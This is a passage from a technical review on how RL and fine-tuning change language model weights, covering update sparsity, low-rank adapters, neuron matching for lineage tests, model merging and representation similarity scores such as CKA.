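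Miahi and Belilovsky found the same pattern in five models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. About 99% of weights had a non-zero gradient at each step, yet about 99% of the bfloat16 values stayed the same. The median weight had a magnitude between 0.01 and 0.018, and at their learning rate of 3 × 10⁻⁶, 95 to 98% of weights were too large for a typical step to change. This is strong evidence against Mukherjee and colleagues' original interpretation that about 70% of the weights in the PRIME run were untouched throughout training. RL probably updates nearly all of them, but by amounts too small to remain after rounding.

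### The dispute over the cause

Rounding explains how an update can be invisible, but not necessarily why the visible changes fall on some weights and not others. Zhu and colleagues explain both with what they call the three-gate theory. (These gates have nothing to do with the gate of a SwiGLU neuron.)

The theory starts from a limit on each step. In RL the model trains on its own answers, so one step changes its output distribution only slightly. Suppose the KL divergence, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ, is at most $K$ between the models before and after the step. Let $\mu$ be the lowest sensitivity of the outputs to weight changes, among the directions in which the update can move. For small $K$, the update $\Delta$ then satisfies approximately

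$$\lVert\Delta\rVert_2\le\sqrt{\frac{2K}{\mu}}$$

This limits the size of the step but not its location. For that, Zhu and colleagues turn to the geometry of the pretrained weights. A singular value decomposition writes a matrix as a sum of simple parts:

$$W=\sum_j\sigma_j\,u_jv_j^{\top}$$

Each part detects one input direction $v_j$ and writes one output direction $u_j$, with strength $\sigma_j$. The principal parts are those with the largest $\sigma_j$. Zhu and colleagues argue that outputs are most sensitive to the principal parts, so a step with a small KL budget mostly changes the other parts. Finally, bfloat16 rounding hides the smallest updates, which makes a biased update look sparse.

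Their evidence is that the changes recur in the same places. In one block of a 1.5-billion-parameter model, five RL runs with different data and algorithms changed overlapping sets of weights. For a typical matrix, about 58% of the weights changed in either of two runs were changed in both, compared with about 44% expected by chance. The changes also fell less often than expected by chance on principal weights, which are the largest entries of a matrix rebuilt from its principal parts. The researchers then rotated some attention matrices of Qwen3-4B-Base without changing the model's function and ran RL again. The overlap with an ordinary run fell to chance in the altered layers but stayed high in all the others.

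Miahi and Belilovsky offer a simpler explanation, that most of the sparsity comes from small learning rates and rounding. RL needs small learning rates to stay stable, and their training became unstable at rates above about 5 × 10⁻⁶. At the small rates that RL needs, most updates are lost to rounding. Zhu and colleagues' results support part of this explanation, since most of the sparsity disappeared when they raised the learning rate. Zhu and colleagues object that precision can't be the whole cause, because their training software accumulates gradients and keeps the optimiser's state in 32 bits. But the measurements with 32-bit master weights show that rounding the copy used in the forward pass is enough to make single steps look sparse.

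Rounding could also produce some of the recurring pattern. The threshold is proportional to the weight's size, so the smallest weights change visibly first, and every run from the same base model starts with the same small weights. Yu and colleagues found that in one run 37% of the visible changes fell on the smallest 10% of weights. Principal weights are often large, so rounding would tend to hide changes to them. The rotation test doesn't rule out this explanation, because rotating a matrix also changes which of its entries are small.

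Mukherjee and colleagues favour a third cause, training on data close to what the model already produces. SFT on a model's own filtered answers left 91% of its weights unchanged, while DPO without earlier SFT on similar data left only about 7%. Removing the explicit KL penalty from an RL run made almost no difference (69% unchanged instead of 70%). Zhang, Mukherjee and Peng (2026) propose a mechanism in *Understanding LLM Parameter Update Sparsity through the Lens of Fisher*. The Fisher information of weight $i$ measures how much the model's own answers $y$ to prompts $x$ change in probability when that weight changes:

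$$F_i=\mathbb{E}\big[(\partial_i\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x))^2\big],\qquad |g_i|\le C\sqrt{F_i}$$

The expected gradient $g_i$ is small wherever $F_i$ is small, as long as $C$, which depends on the training signal, is not too large. Before RL began, the researchers selected the 0.1% of weights with the highest $F_i$ in a 1.7-billion-parameter model and trained only those. This recovered 85% of the improvement from full training on maths problems, and training the top 5% recovered 99%. Random selections of the same size did much worse.

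The location of an update matters for learning, but a small gradient does not necessarily produce a small update, because Adam rescales each gradient. Most plausibly, learning rate and rounding largely determine how many stored weights change, while sensitivity helps determine which changes improve the model.

### Longer runs change more weights

If updates accumulate in a master copy, more and more stored weights should change as training continues. In *Sparsity Curse*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2026) found that the share of weights unchanged since the start fell gradually across checkpoints of a 1-billion and a 4-billion-parameter model trained with PPO, a common RL algorithm. Mukherjee and colleagues had seen it fall towards about 80% in the PRIME run. In Zhu and colleagues' recount, a model with more than 3,000 steps of RL kept 38% of its weights unchanged, while three others from the same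 starting point kept 46 to 54%. Training length isn't the only factor, since DeepSeek-R1-Zero kept 86% unchanged after 8,000 steps.

The total number of changed weights grows during training, even though Hu and colleagues report that sparsity tends to rise. They compare each update with the one just before it, so weights that change at different steps still add to the total. The total grows slowly because many updates change the same weights. By the tenth update, about three-quarters of the changed weights in a typical matrix had changed before.

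### How far SFT and RL move the weights

Counting changed weights treats a tiny change and a large one alike. Yu and colleagues also measured distance, as the length of the whole update divided by the length of the original weights:

$$r=\frac{\lVert W_{\text{new}}-W_{\text{old}}\rVert}{\lVert W_{\text{old}}\rVert}$$

RL moved the weights by 0.04% to 0.5% of their length, and two SFT runs moved them by 0.7% and 0.8%. Distillation, in which developers trained a small Qwen maths model on answers written by DeepSeek-R1, moved the weights by 12%. The resulting model, R1-Qwen, is the starting point for DeepScaleR and many other RL experiments, so the RL figures often cover only the last and smallest part of the total change from a base model.

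Zhu and colleagues add that SFT rotates a matrix's principal directions and changes its singular values much more than RL does. But it is unclear how much of this difference comes from the training objective. In Yu and colleagues' most closely matched comparison, both runs started from R1-Qwen and used the same prompts and teacher model. One run used SFT on the teacher's answers, and the other used on-policy distillation, where the student writes the answers and the teacher scores each token. SFT left 27% of weights unchanged and on-policy distillation left 82%, but SFT also used a learning rate ten times higher and three passes over the data instead of one.

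The SFT and RL ranges overlap. Wu and colleagues list an SFT model with 60% of its weights unchanged and an RL model with 47%. The learning rate may matter as much as the choice between SFT and RL. *AuroraRL* (2026) puts typical RL learning rates at around one millionth, a hundredth of typical pretraining rates.

### Sparse in parameters, dense in neurons

A sparse update is unlikely to leave most neurons unchanged and rewrite only a few, because the changed weights are spread evenly across matrices. If each neuron's input weights form a row of 4,096 numbers, and a fifth of all weights change at random places, then about 800 weights change in each row. The chance that a given row has no changes is about 1 in $10^{397}$. Even if only 4% of weights change, about 160 change in each row.

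Yet the neuron's direction hardly turns. If its weights are all about 0.02 in size, the gap between neighbouring bfloat16 values is about 0.00012. If each changed weight moves by one such gap, the row moves by

$$\sqrt{0.2}\times\frac{0.00012}{0.02}\approx0.0027$$

times its own length. That turns it by at most 0.16 degrees, for a cosine similarity of about 0.999996 with the old row. An update can therefore be sparse in parameters and still touch every neuron, without turning any of them noticeably.

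Zhu and colleagues found that frequently changed weights cluster in bands, especially along the rows of the attention layers' query, key and value matrices and the columns of their output matrices. If similar bands follow the neurons of feed-forward layers, some neurons change much more than others, and an average over all neurons would hide the difference.

The total distance still limits how many neurons can turn far. Yang and colleagues found a cosine similarity of 0.99 between value vectors before and after DPO. To turn that far, a vector must move about 0.14 times its length, which makes the squared distance about 0.02 times its squared length. The squared length of the whole update is $r^2$ times that of the weights. If all the vectors are about equally long, at most a fraction $r^2/0.02$ of them can have turned that far. The table applies this limit to four training runs that Yu and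 colleagues measured.

| Training run | Weights unchanged | Relative change $r$ | Most vectors that can have fallen to a cosine of 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| RL (DeepScaleR) | 77% | 0.07% | 1 in 38,000 |
| RL (JustRL) | 34% | 0.50% | 1 in 800 |
| SFT on DeepScaleR's answers | 27% | 0.83% | 1 in 290 |
| Distillation from DeepSeek-R1 | 3% | 11.9% | 7 in 10 |

The two RL runs differ greatly in sparsity, but neither can have turned more than a tiny share of its neurons that far. For the distillation run, the limit is too loose to rule out widespread change, so anyone who wants to apply base-model findings to such a model has to compare the neurons directly.

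### Low-rank adapters

Many developers don't update all the weights. In low-rank adaptation (LoRA), they freeze the original matrix $W$ and train two thin matrices whose product they add to it:

$$W'=W+BA$$

If $W$ has $n$ rows and $d$ columns, $B$ is $n$ by $q$ and $A$ is $q$ by $d$, where the chosen rank $q$ is often between 8 and 64. LoRA can change every entry of the matrix, but the update has a rank of at most $q$. This is roughly the reverse of the pattern that Mukherjee and colleagues found after RL.

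For neurons, the simplest case is $q=1$. The matrix $A$ is then a single direction $a$, and $B$ holds one number $b_i$ per neuron. Applied to the input weights, the adapter gives

$$k_i'=k_i+b_i\,a,\qquad k_i'\cdot x=k_i\cdot x+b_i\,(a\cdot x)$$

The input weights of all the neurons in the layer move along the same direction $a$, each by its own amount. This can change many neurons' responses at once to an input with a large component along $a$, but has no effect on their responses to an input at right angles to $a$. If the change to a neuron's input weights, $b_i a$, is at right angles to the original weights $k_i$ and a tenth as long, the cosine similarity between the old and new weights is still 0.995.

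*LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning* (2024) compares how the two methods change a weight matrix's singular vectors, the directions $u_j$ and $v_j$. Full fine-tuning only slightly altered the strongest singular vectors, but after LoRA some of the strongest were unlike any in the original matrix. These "intruder dimensions" grew stronger and changed direction as training continued. They did not appear in a Llama 2 model fine-tuned for maths with LoRA at rank 2,048, which behaved much like full fine-tuning. So a low-rank adapter can leave most of each neuron's weights intact and still make a layer respond strongly to a direction that had no special role in the base model and would be missing from labels made from that model's neurons.

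Later work on RL suggests that the contrast depends on the kind of training. Zhu and colleagues cite a finding that LoRA can match full-parameter RL even at rank 1, which they attribute to RL making small changes outside the principal directions. They also tested PiSSA, a LoRA variant that starts the adapter from the principal directions, and found no clear gain over ordinary LoRA. At high learning rates, PiSSA often collapsed earlier.

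To test how much of an update's effect comes from its strongest directions, Yu and colleagues kept only the top 1% of singular directions in each update matrix and rescaled the result to the original update's size. For on-policy distillation, the model then scored 41.5% on a set of competition problems, slightly above the 39.4% it scored with the full update. The same operation on the SFT update reduced the score from 38.3% to 1.7%.

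Low-rank adapters work well even though RL updates have been found to be nearly full-rank. This may be partly because an update can have a few strong directions that carry the new behaviour and many faint ones that still count towards its rank. Rounding alone can create faint directions. For example, a two-by-two matrix of ones has rank 1, but if rounding sets one entry to zero, the rank becomes 2.

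## Weight matching: pairing the neurons of a base model with those of its fine-tuned version

The size of an update limits how many neurons can have swapped positions, but this limit rules out very little after heavy training, such as the distillation run that moved a model's weights by 12%. Weight matching is a more direct check. It finds each base-model neuron's closest counterpart in the fine-tuned model and checks whether the two have the same index.

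### How the matching works

Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) give a clear version of this procedure in *Independence Tests for Language Models*. They wanted to tell whether one open-weight model descends from another, for instance when a developer suspects an unlicensed copy.

For each layer, the procedure computes the cosine similarity $C_{ij}$ between the input weights $k_i$ of every neuron in one model and the input weights $k'_j$ of every neuron in the other. A layer of Llama-2-7B has 11,008 neurons, so this table has about 121 million entries. An algorithm then finds the one-to-one pairing $\pi$ with the highest total similarity:

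$$\pi=\arg\max_{\pi}\sum_{i=1}^{n}C_{i,\pi(i)}$$

Mathematicians call this a linear assignment problem, and standard methods solve it exactly. The pairing has to be one-to-one because two neurons may have the same favourite partner, as in this small example:

| | New neuron 1 | New neuron 2 | New neuron 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old neuron 1 | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0 |
| Old neuron 2 | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0 |
| Old neuron 3 | 0 | 0 | 0.95 |

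Neurons 1 and 2 of the base model both most resemble neuron 1 of the fine-tuned model. Pairing each neuron with the one at the same index gives a total similarity of 1.95, but swapping the first two neurons' partners gives 2.60, so the algorithm swaps them.

The last step compares $\pi$ with the identity, the pairing in which every neuron keeps its index. Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues use Spearman's rank correlation:

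$$r=1-\frac{6\sum_i(\pi(i)-i)^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

It equals 1 for the identity and is close to 0 for a random order of many neurons. In the small example it is 0.5.

The test then converts $r$ into a p-value, the probability of a correlation at least this high if the two models had started from independent random weights. Every ordering of the neurons would then be equally likely, because random initialisation makes all orders equally likely and training with Adam gives the same result whether the neurons are reordered before or after. Fisher's method combines the p-values of all the layers into one. A second version of the test compares the neurons' activations on a set of random tokens instead of their weights.

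### Tests of shared ancestry

Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues applied both versions to 21 public models with the Llama-7B architecture, from six unrelated families. Of the 210 possible pairs, 69 share an ancestor, and all 69 had a p-value at the reported floor of 2.2 × 10⁻³⁰⁸, about the smallest number that 64-bit arithmetic can store at full precision. These include pairs with Llemma, a maths model trained on 750 billion more tokens than Llama 2, an increase of over a third.

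The p-values of unrelated pairs were spread evenly between 0 and 1, as they should be. Llama 2 and the original LLaMA, for example, had a p-value of 0.60 on the weight version of the test. Training on the same data doesn't produce the same neuron order either. The researchers trained two 7-billion-parameter OLMo models on one dataset from different random weights, and after 18 billion tokens the p-value was 0.82.

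Comparing two models' outputs is an unreliable way to tell whether one descends from the other. CodeLlama descends from Llama 2 and the original LLaMA does not, yet CodeLlama's predictions differ more from Llama 2's than the original LLaMA's do.

### What the p-values leave open

It would be easy to read 2.2 × 10⁻³⁰⁸ as proof that every neuron kept its place, but the floor is surprisingly easy to reach. Fisher's method adds the logarithms of 32 p-values, so modest evidence in each layer accumulates. If all the layers contribute equally, each needs a p-value of only about 4 × 10⁻¹². The conversion from correlation to p-value uses

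$$t=r\sqrt{\frac{n-2}{1-r^2}}$$

and a p-value of 4 × 10⁻¹² corresponds to $t\approx6.8$. With 11,008 neurons, that means $r\approx0.065$.

If some neurons stay at their own index and the rest end up in random order, $r$ is roughly the share that stayed. About 715 neurons per layer staying in place would be enough to produce the result, and the other 10,300 could be in random order. A single layer with $r\approx0.37$ would also be enough, even if the neurons in the other 31 layers were in random order. A high correlation doesn't require exact matches either. Moving every neuron up by one index, and the last one to the front, would leave none in place and still give $r=0.9995$.

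The tests therefore show shared ancestry, as intended, but not how many neurons stayed in place. The true correlations may be close to 1, but the floor hides them. The weight version also uses only one of a gated neuron's three weight vectors, so it gives no information about the gate $g_i$ or the value vector $v_i$.

### Shuffling the neurons of a chat model

Thakur and Khoury (2026) come closer to a count in *Training Leaves Traces*. They measured the cosine similarity between weights at the same positions in four base models and a tuned version of each, then shuffled the neurons in the tuned model's feed-forward layers. Shuffling lowered the similarity by 0.934 to 0.993. The drop would have been small if post-training had already scrambled the neurons' order.

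The drop in cosine after shuffling also limits how many neurons can have moved. Suppose that all the neurons' weight vectors are equally long, that a share $f$ of the neurons traded places with unrelated ones, and that the rest did not change. The cosine before shuffling would then be about $1-f$. If the shuffled cosine isn't negative, the drop is at most about $1-f$, so $f$ is at most about one minus the drop.

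| Base model and its tuned version | Drop in cosine after shuffling | Most neurons that can have moved |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 7B, chat | 0.993 | 0.7% |
| Llama-3 8B, instruction-tuned | 0.949 | 5.1% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, instruction-tuned | 0.948 | 5.2% |
| Mistral 7B, instruction-tuned | 0.934 | 6.6% |

The real shares are probably much smaller. Even unrelated models had cosines of 0.089 and 0.158 in this study. Any such baseline similarity that remains after shuffling makes the drop smaller, even if no neuron has moved. *Shadow-FT* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) also reports that the base and instruct weights of Llama 3.1 8B, a close relative of one of these models, differ by less than 2% on average. A difference that small would be unlikely if one neuron in twenty had changed places.

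Thakur and Khoury's main tool is a lineage score based on the product $M=W_{\text{down}}W_{\text{up}}$ for each layer, which doesn't change when the neurons are reordered. Trained models tend to share a component of $M$ proportional to the identity matrix, whether or not they are related. Thakur and Khoury remove this component, take the cosine between what remains in the two models, and average it over the layers. Llama-2-chat scored 0.995 against its base model, and seven unrelated models scored near zero.

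CodeLlama, which went through long further pretraining, scored only 0.336. Reordering neurons can't lower this score, so training must have changed their weights. As a rough estimate, if the up and down matrices changed equally and independently, each has a cosine of about $\sqrt{0.336}\approx0.58$ with its original, and a typical neuron's weight vectors would have rotated by about 55 degrees.

Matching could still pair such a neuron with its original in the base model. In the 4,096 dimensions of Llama 2's residual stream, two random directions typically have a cosine of about 0.016 in magnitude, and the best of 11,008 random candidates reaches only about 0.06, so a cosine of 0.58 is far above chance. This is probably why Llemma, which was trained from CodeLlama, still matches Llama 2 so clearly. A neuron can therefore keep its index through long training but change enough to need a new label.

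### When the indices do change

Someone who wants to hide a copied model can shuffle its neurons, so that comparing the pairing with the identity permutation no longer reveals the copy. Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues therefore designed another test for gated layers. They match the neurons once by the outputs of the gate weights and once by the outputs of the up weights, then check whether the two pairings agree. The pairings should agree for neurons with a common origin, even after shuffling.

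The researchers tried to defeat this test by retraining. In Vicuna, a fine-tuned Llama 2, they replaced one feed-forward layer at a time with a randomly initialised layer of twice the width, which they trained to reproduce the old layer's outputs on random inputs. In all 32 layers, the two pairings with the original Llama 2 still agreed far more than expected by chance. So the function of a gated layer seems to determine at least some of its neurons, apart from their order. This fits the theory that, because of the nonlinearity, a layer's neurons can be permuted but not generally rotated without changing its function.

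Pruning, which shrinks a model by removing parts of it, changes neurons' indices. Meta made Llama 3.2-3B by pruning Llama 3.1-8B, which cut each feed-forward layer from 14,336 neurons to 8,192. Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues matched the first layers of the two models by activations and found that the remaining neurons came from all over the original layer. A label for neuron 1,900 of the larger model therefore can't be carried over by index, but the pairing shows where to look for that neuron in the smaller model.

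### Matching by weights and matching by activations

In an older experiment, described in *Dataless Knowledge Fusion by Merging Weights of Language Models*, Jin, Ren and colleagues (2022) fine-tuned two copies of RoBERTa, a small language model from 2019, on different emotion-classification datasets. They computed the distance between every pair of weight vectors in the feed-forward layers. Vectors at the same index were much closer than any others, and the matching algorithm returned the identity permutation, pairing each neuron with the one at the same index. The experiment compared two fine-tuned models with each other rather than with their base model, but the two are unlikely to have independently reordered their neurons in the same way.

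Matching by activations gave a different result. Jin and colleagues recorded the activations $Z_A$ and $Z_B$ of the two models on a set of examples and used $Z_A^{\top}Z_B$ as the table of similarities. The large entries were not on the diagonal, so the algorithm returned a permutation that moved neurons. But when they reordered one model with this permutation and averaged the two, the result performed far worse than averaging without reordering. The permutation was evidently wrong, though they did not establish why.

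One plausible cause is that each entry of $Z_A^{\top}Z_B$ is an inner product, so it depends on how strongly the neurons fire as well as on which inputs activate them. Suppose that on two texts, neuron 1 has activations $(4,2)$ and neuron 2 has $(2,2)$. In the other model, neuron 1 fires half as strongly, $(2,1)$, and neuron 2 fires one and a half times as strongly, $(3,3)$. Each neuron has a cosine of 1 with its counterpart, but the inner products add up to $10+12=22$ for the correct pairing and $18+6=24$ for the swapped one, so the algorithm swaps them.

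The activation test on the Llama models used cosines and detected all 69 related pairs. This result fits this explanation but doesn't confirm it, since a weak correlation would have been enough for detection. The two RoBERTa models had also learned from different datasets, so some neurons may really have responded differently. Repeating the RoBERTa experiment with cosines would help separate these causes.

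Some methods assume the identity pairing. In *Let's Focus on Neuron*, Xu, Zhan and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned Llama-2-7b-chat and compared each neuron (their term for a row of any weight matrix) with the one at the same index before training. They then restarted from the original model and trained only the neurons whose direction had changed most, about 9% of the parameters. With 20,000 English-to-Chinese examples, this gave a translation score of 28.7, against 22.2 for training all parameters. The selection would make little sense if fine-tuning reordered neurons, but the gain is weak evidence for the pairing, because a low-rank adapter of similar size reached 27.2 without selecting any neurons.

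### Neurons in models trained from different seeds

The stable neuron order of fine-tuned models is more notable when compared with models that share an architecture but not their initial weights. Nandan, Chou and colleagues (2025), in *Universal Neurons in GPT-2*, compared five GPT-2 models trained from different random seeds. They recorded activations on 5 million tokens and, for each neuron in one model, found the most strongly correlated neuron in another, at any index. Because some correlation arises by chance among thousands of candidates, they subtracted the best correlation with a randomly rotated version of the same layer. They called a neuron universal if the difference was above 0.5.

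Only 5.7% of neurons passed, compared with 11.3% at a threshold of 0.4 and 2.4% at 0.6. Most individual neurons therefore have no close counterpart in a model from another seed, so no reordering could make the two neuron bases match. The models may still have learned the same things, because one model may use several neurons to compute what another computes with one.

Within a single run, the universal neurons were much more stable. Over 80% of those at one checkpoint were still universal 100,000 steps later, rising to over 90% in the last two layers. The researchers also report that switching off all the universal neurons disrupted predictions far more than switching off all the others. That is hard to believe if the others were the remaining 94% of neurons, so the comparison may have used a smaller control group.

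### What model merging adds

People often combine fine-tuned models by averaging their weights entry by entry. This relies on each index holding roughly the same neuron in every model, because averaging two unrelated neurons produces a blend that matches neither.

Averaging the weights of models fine-tuned from a common base often works without aligning their neurons first. Jin and colleagues fine-tuned pairs of RoBERTa models on differently skewed samples of the same data, for eight language-understanding tasks. The individual models scored 71.8 on average, and the models made by averaging each pair's weights scored 74.2. Crisostomi (2026) notes in the doctoral thesis *Model Merging* that roughly 30% of the models on one public leaderboard had been made by merging. Models trained from different seeds usually need their neurons aligned before averaging. Crisostomi attributes the difference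 partly to pretraining, which fixes the arrangement of the neurons before the copies are fine-tuned separately.

Plain averaging can also fail for models with a common base, even if their neurons haven't been reordered. When Jin and colleagues averaged five emotion classifiers based on DeBERTa-large, the result scored 3.0, far below the individual models' average of 27.6. Their merging method, which takes into account the inputs each layer receives in each model but doesn't realign the neurons, scored 38.3 on the same five models. It should have failed too if the neurons had been in different orders.

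Merging is still a coarse test, because a merged model could score well with a few dozen misplaced neurons per layer. But successful merges make wholesale reordering very unlikely, and this evidence covers many more models than anyone has matched neuron by neuron.

### Does instruction tuning rotate feed-forward knowledge?

*From Language Modeling to Instruction Following* (Wu et al., 2024) concludes that instruction tuning rotates the knowledge in feed-forward layers, which seems to contradict the account above. *Automatic or Controlled?* (2026) summarises the claim as a rotation of "feed-forward representations toward user-oriented tasks". In this description, the rotation applies to the content that a layer represents, which is different from the axes of its neuron basis.

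The claim would conflict with the weights if it meant that tuning literally rotates the neuron basis. If tuning rotated pairs of orthogonal, equally long neurons into each other by an angle $\theta$, each neuron's cosine similarity with its old version would be $\cos\theta$. For Llama-2-chat, the shuffling experiment implies an average cosine of at least 0.993, so a uniform rotation could be no larger than about 7 degrees. For the tuned Mistral model, the same calculation allows up to 21 degrees, although baseline similarity probably accounts for part of that.

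The principal directions of a layer's value vectors, along which the vectors vary most, can turn much further than the vectors themselves. Suppose the variance is 1.01 along one axis and 1.00 along another. If every value vector moves by just 0.5% of its length in a coordinated way, the principal directions can turn by 32 degrees. Studying only these directions would show a substantial rotation, even though comparing the neurons by index would show almost no change. A shift towards user-oriented tasks can therefore occur while individual neurons barely change, so a reported rotation is not enough reason to discard labels made on the base model.

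## Representation similarity scores: what they can and cannot detect

Weight matching shows where each neuron is, but not whether it still responds to the same inputs. Checking that requires comparing the two models' activations on the same text. Most published comparisons reduce the two models' activations across a whole layer to a single score. Several of the most popular scores are the same whether or not the neuron basis has stayed fixed.

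### How the scores work

Let $X$ and $Y$ be the activations of the two models, with one row per input and one column per neuron. Researchers often apply the same scores to the residual stream, where each column is one coordinate. For every score here except cosine similarity, they first subtract each column's mean.

The most widely used score is linear centred kernel alignment (CKA):

$$\mathrm{CKA}(X,Y)=\frac{\lVert Y^{\top}X\rVert_F^2}{\lVert X^{\top}X\rVert_F\,\lVert Y^{\top}Y\rVert_F}$$

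Here $\lVert\cdot\rVert_F$ is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. An equivalent way to compute CKA is to take the dot product of the activations for every pair of inputs in each model, then measure how well the two tables of dot products agree. Rotating the axes doesn't change any dot product, so it doesn't change CKA.

Canonical correlation analysis (CCA) looks for a weighted sum of the first model's neurons and a weighted sum of the second's that correlate as strongly as possible. It then looks for further pairs that are uncorrelated with the earlier ones, and averages the correlations:

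$$\rho_i=\max_{a_i,\,b_i}\mathrm{corr}(Xa_i,\,Yb_i)$$

The weights can be anything, so CCA ignores every invertible linear map, including those that stretch some directions more than others. The orthogonal Procrustes distance is stricter. It rotates or reflects one set of activations to bring it as close as possible to the other, after scaling both to the same overall size:

$$d(X,Y)=\min_{Q^{\top}Q=I}\lVert X-YQ\rVert_F$$

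Plain cosine similarity compares the two models' activation vectors for the same token, coordinate by coordinate, and averages over tokens. It therefore compares the rows of $X$ and $Y$. Neuron correlation compares columns. *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale* (2026) gives the usual formula for neuron $i$ in one model and neuron $j$ in the other, over $N$ tokens:

$$r_{ij}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{t}\frac{x_{ti}-\mu_i}{\sigma_i}\cdot\frac{y_{tj}-\mu_j}{\sigma_j}$$

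Here $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are each neuron's mean and standard deviation. Setting $j=i$ tests whether the neuron at index $i$ still responds to the same inputs after fine-tuning.

If the neurons might have changed places, they have to be paired first, as in weight matching. Khosla and Williams (2023), in *Soft Matching Distance*, extend this pairing to layers of different sizes. They treat the neurons of one layer as warehouses that must ship their goods to the neurons of the other at the lowest total cost:

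$$d_{\mathrm{soft}}(X,Y)=\sqrt{\min_{P}\sum_{i,j}P_{ij}\,\lVert x_i-y_j\rVert^2}$$

Here $x_i$ and $y_j$ are columns, and $P_{ij}\ge0$ is the weight given to matching neuron $i$ with neuron $j$. Each neuron in a layer has an equal share of the total weight. When the layers have the same size, the optimal $P$ is a one-to-one pairing. A related score, the soft matching correlation, maximises $\sum P_{ij}r_{ij}$ instead.

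| Score | Changes if neurons are reordered? | Changes if axes rotate? | Changes if each neuron is rescaled separately? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | No | No | Yes |
| CCA | No | No | No |
| Procrustes distance | No | No | Yes |
| Cosine similarity | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Same-index correlation | Yes | Yes | No |
| Soft matching distance | No | Yes | Yes |
| Soft matching correlation | No | Yes | No |

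The last column assumes positive factors. A matching algorithm that looks for high correlations would miss a gated neuron whose sign has flipped.

### Two neurons rotated by 45 degrees

Suppose two neurons have activations $(1,1)$, $(1,-1)$, $(-1,1)$ and $(-1,-1)$ on four inputs. They are uncorrelated and have equal variance. Rotating the axes by 45 degrees gives two new neurons:

$$y_1=\frac{x_1+x_2}{\sqrt2},\qquad y_2=\frac{x_2-x_1}{\sqrt2}$$

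The four activation vectors become $(1.41,0)$, $(0,-1.41)$, $(0,1.41)$ and $(-1.41,0)$. $X^{\top}X$ and $Y^{\top}Y$ are both 4 times the identity, and $Y^{\top}X$ is 4 times a rotation matrix. The numerator and denominator of CKA are therefore both 32, so CKA is exactly 1. CCA is also 1, and the Procrustes distance is 0.

Yet each new neuron has a correlation of only 0.71 in magnitude with each old one, and the soft matching correlation and average cosine similarity are also 0.71. The gap between these scores and CKA can be much greater in a large layer. If a random rotation mixed 11,008 independent neurons of equal variance, the best match for a typical neuron would have a correlation of about 0.04, and CKA would still be 1.

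CKA can also fall even when every neuron keeps its role. If the first neuron in the example fires three times as strongly, both neurons still correlate perfectly with their old versions, but CKA drops to 0.78. The CKA between a base model and its tuned version, whether high or low, therefore doesn't show whether the neuron basis stayed fixed.

### When the axes of two networks must agree

A nonlinearity makes it hard to rotate a network's neurons while keeping the network working. *Contravariance Theory* (Yamins and Nayebi, 2026) proves a related theorem about pairs of networks. Suppose a linear map plus a constant converts the inputs of one network's ReLU neurons into those of the other's, and a second such map does the same one layer later. Then every neuron whose nonlinearity affects the next layer on the task must have its own counterpart in the other network, identical up to rescaling.

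The proof relies on the fact that a ReLU neuron's output bends where its input crosses zero. If two neurons receive inputs $u$ and $v$, the layer's output bends along $u=0$ and $v=0$. Rotating these inputs by 45 degrees moves the bends to $u+v=0$ and $v-u=0$. No linear map can remove a bend or move it to different inputs, so the outputs of the original and rotated layers can't be linearly related unless their bends coincide.

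If solving the task to a given loss requires at least $m$ such neurons in a layer of width $d$, then at least a fraction $m/d$ of the neurons must match. Yamins and Nayebi also prove an approximate version, and show that in networks without redundant neurons, agreement at the last layer implies agreement at earlier layers. In transformers, the result applies to feed-forward neurons and attention heads but not to the coordinates of the residual stream.

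The theorem gives CKA a possible use, because Yamins and Nayebi show that a near-perfect CKA implies a good Procrustes alignment, which is the kind of linear relation the theorem requires. But a researcher would have to measure CKA both at the neurons' inputs and after the layer, and know that the model uses most of its neurons. Nobody has calculated $m$ for a real language model, and the main proofs cover ReLU and a smooth variant, not the SwiGLU layers of most current models. Nandan and colleagues could match 5.7% of neurons between GPT-2 models from different seeds, which suggests that real language models are far from the ideal case.

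Measurements on trained networks show partial agreement between axes. Khosla and Williams took pairs of image classifiers trained from different seeds, gradually rotated one network's activations towards a random basis, and found that the soft matching correlation fell steadily. The original axes therefore agreed better than chance, even between different architectures. *Partially canonical axes in large language model representations* (2026) reports a similar result for 12 language models, whose original axes lined up with a set of target features better than randomly rotated axes did, but much less well than optimally rotated axes. One rotation shared across 16 feature tasks did as well as a separate rotation for each task.

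Low scores on axis-sensitive measures don't prove that two models have learned different features. *Superposition disentanglement of neural representations reveals hidden alignment* (2025) points out that two models can superpose the same features differently across their neurons. *Polymorphism Is Rotation* applied the same SAE to the residual streams of Pythia-70m models trained from different seeds and found that at most 8% of the SAE's features fired similarly in both models (correlation above 0.5). After a best-fit rotation, 15 to 51% did.

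### What dominates CKA

CKA has a second weakness that has nothing to do with rotation. It depends on squared variances, so a few strong directions can outweigh all the others. If a layer's variance along its principal components is $\lambda_1,\lambda_2,\dots$, then deleting all but the first $k$ components gives

$$\mathrm{CKA}=\sqrt{\frac{\sum_{i\le k}\lambda_i^2}{\sum_{i}\lambda_i^2}}$$

If a representation has one component with variance 100 and 767 components with variance 1, deleting the 767 weak ones removes 88% of the total variance, but the result still has a CKA of 0.96 with the original.

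Ding, Denain and Steinhardt (2021), in *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing*, found this problem in BERT, a language model from 2018. They deleted principal components from its last layer, weakest first, until each score showed a larger difference than it did between two BERTs trained from different seeds. For CKA, they had to delete 97% of the components, which lowered the accuracy of a linear probe for sentiment from 80% to 63%, where guessing would give 50%. For the Procrustes distance they had to delete about 85%, and for a weighted form of CCA about 55%. But this form of CCA was too sensitive to the seed, since layer 7 of one BERT scored as closer to every other layer of the same model than to layer 7 of the other BERT.

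Using too few inputs can also inflate CKA. If two models had random, unrelated activations spread evenly over 4,096 dimensions, 200 inputs would give a CKA of about 0.95, because in that many dimensions nearly all pairs of inputs are close to orthogonal in both models. Real activations concentrate in fewer directions, which reduces this inflation, but a score computed from a few hundred inputs still needs a baseline from unrelated models.

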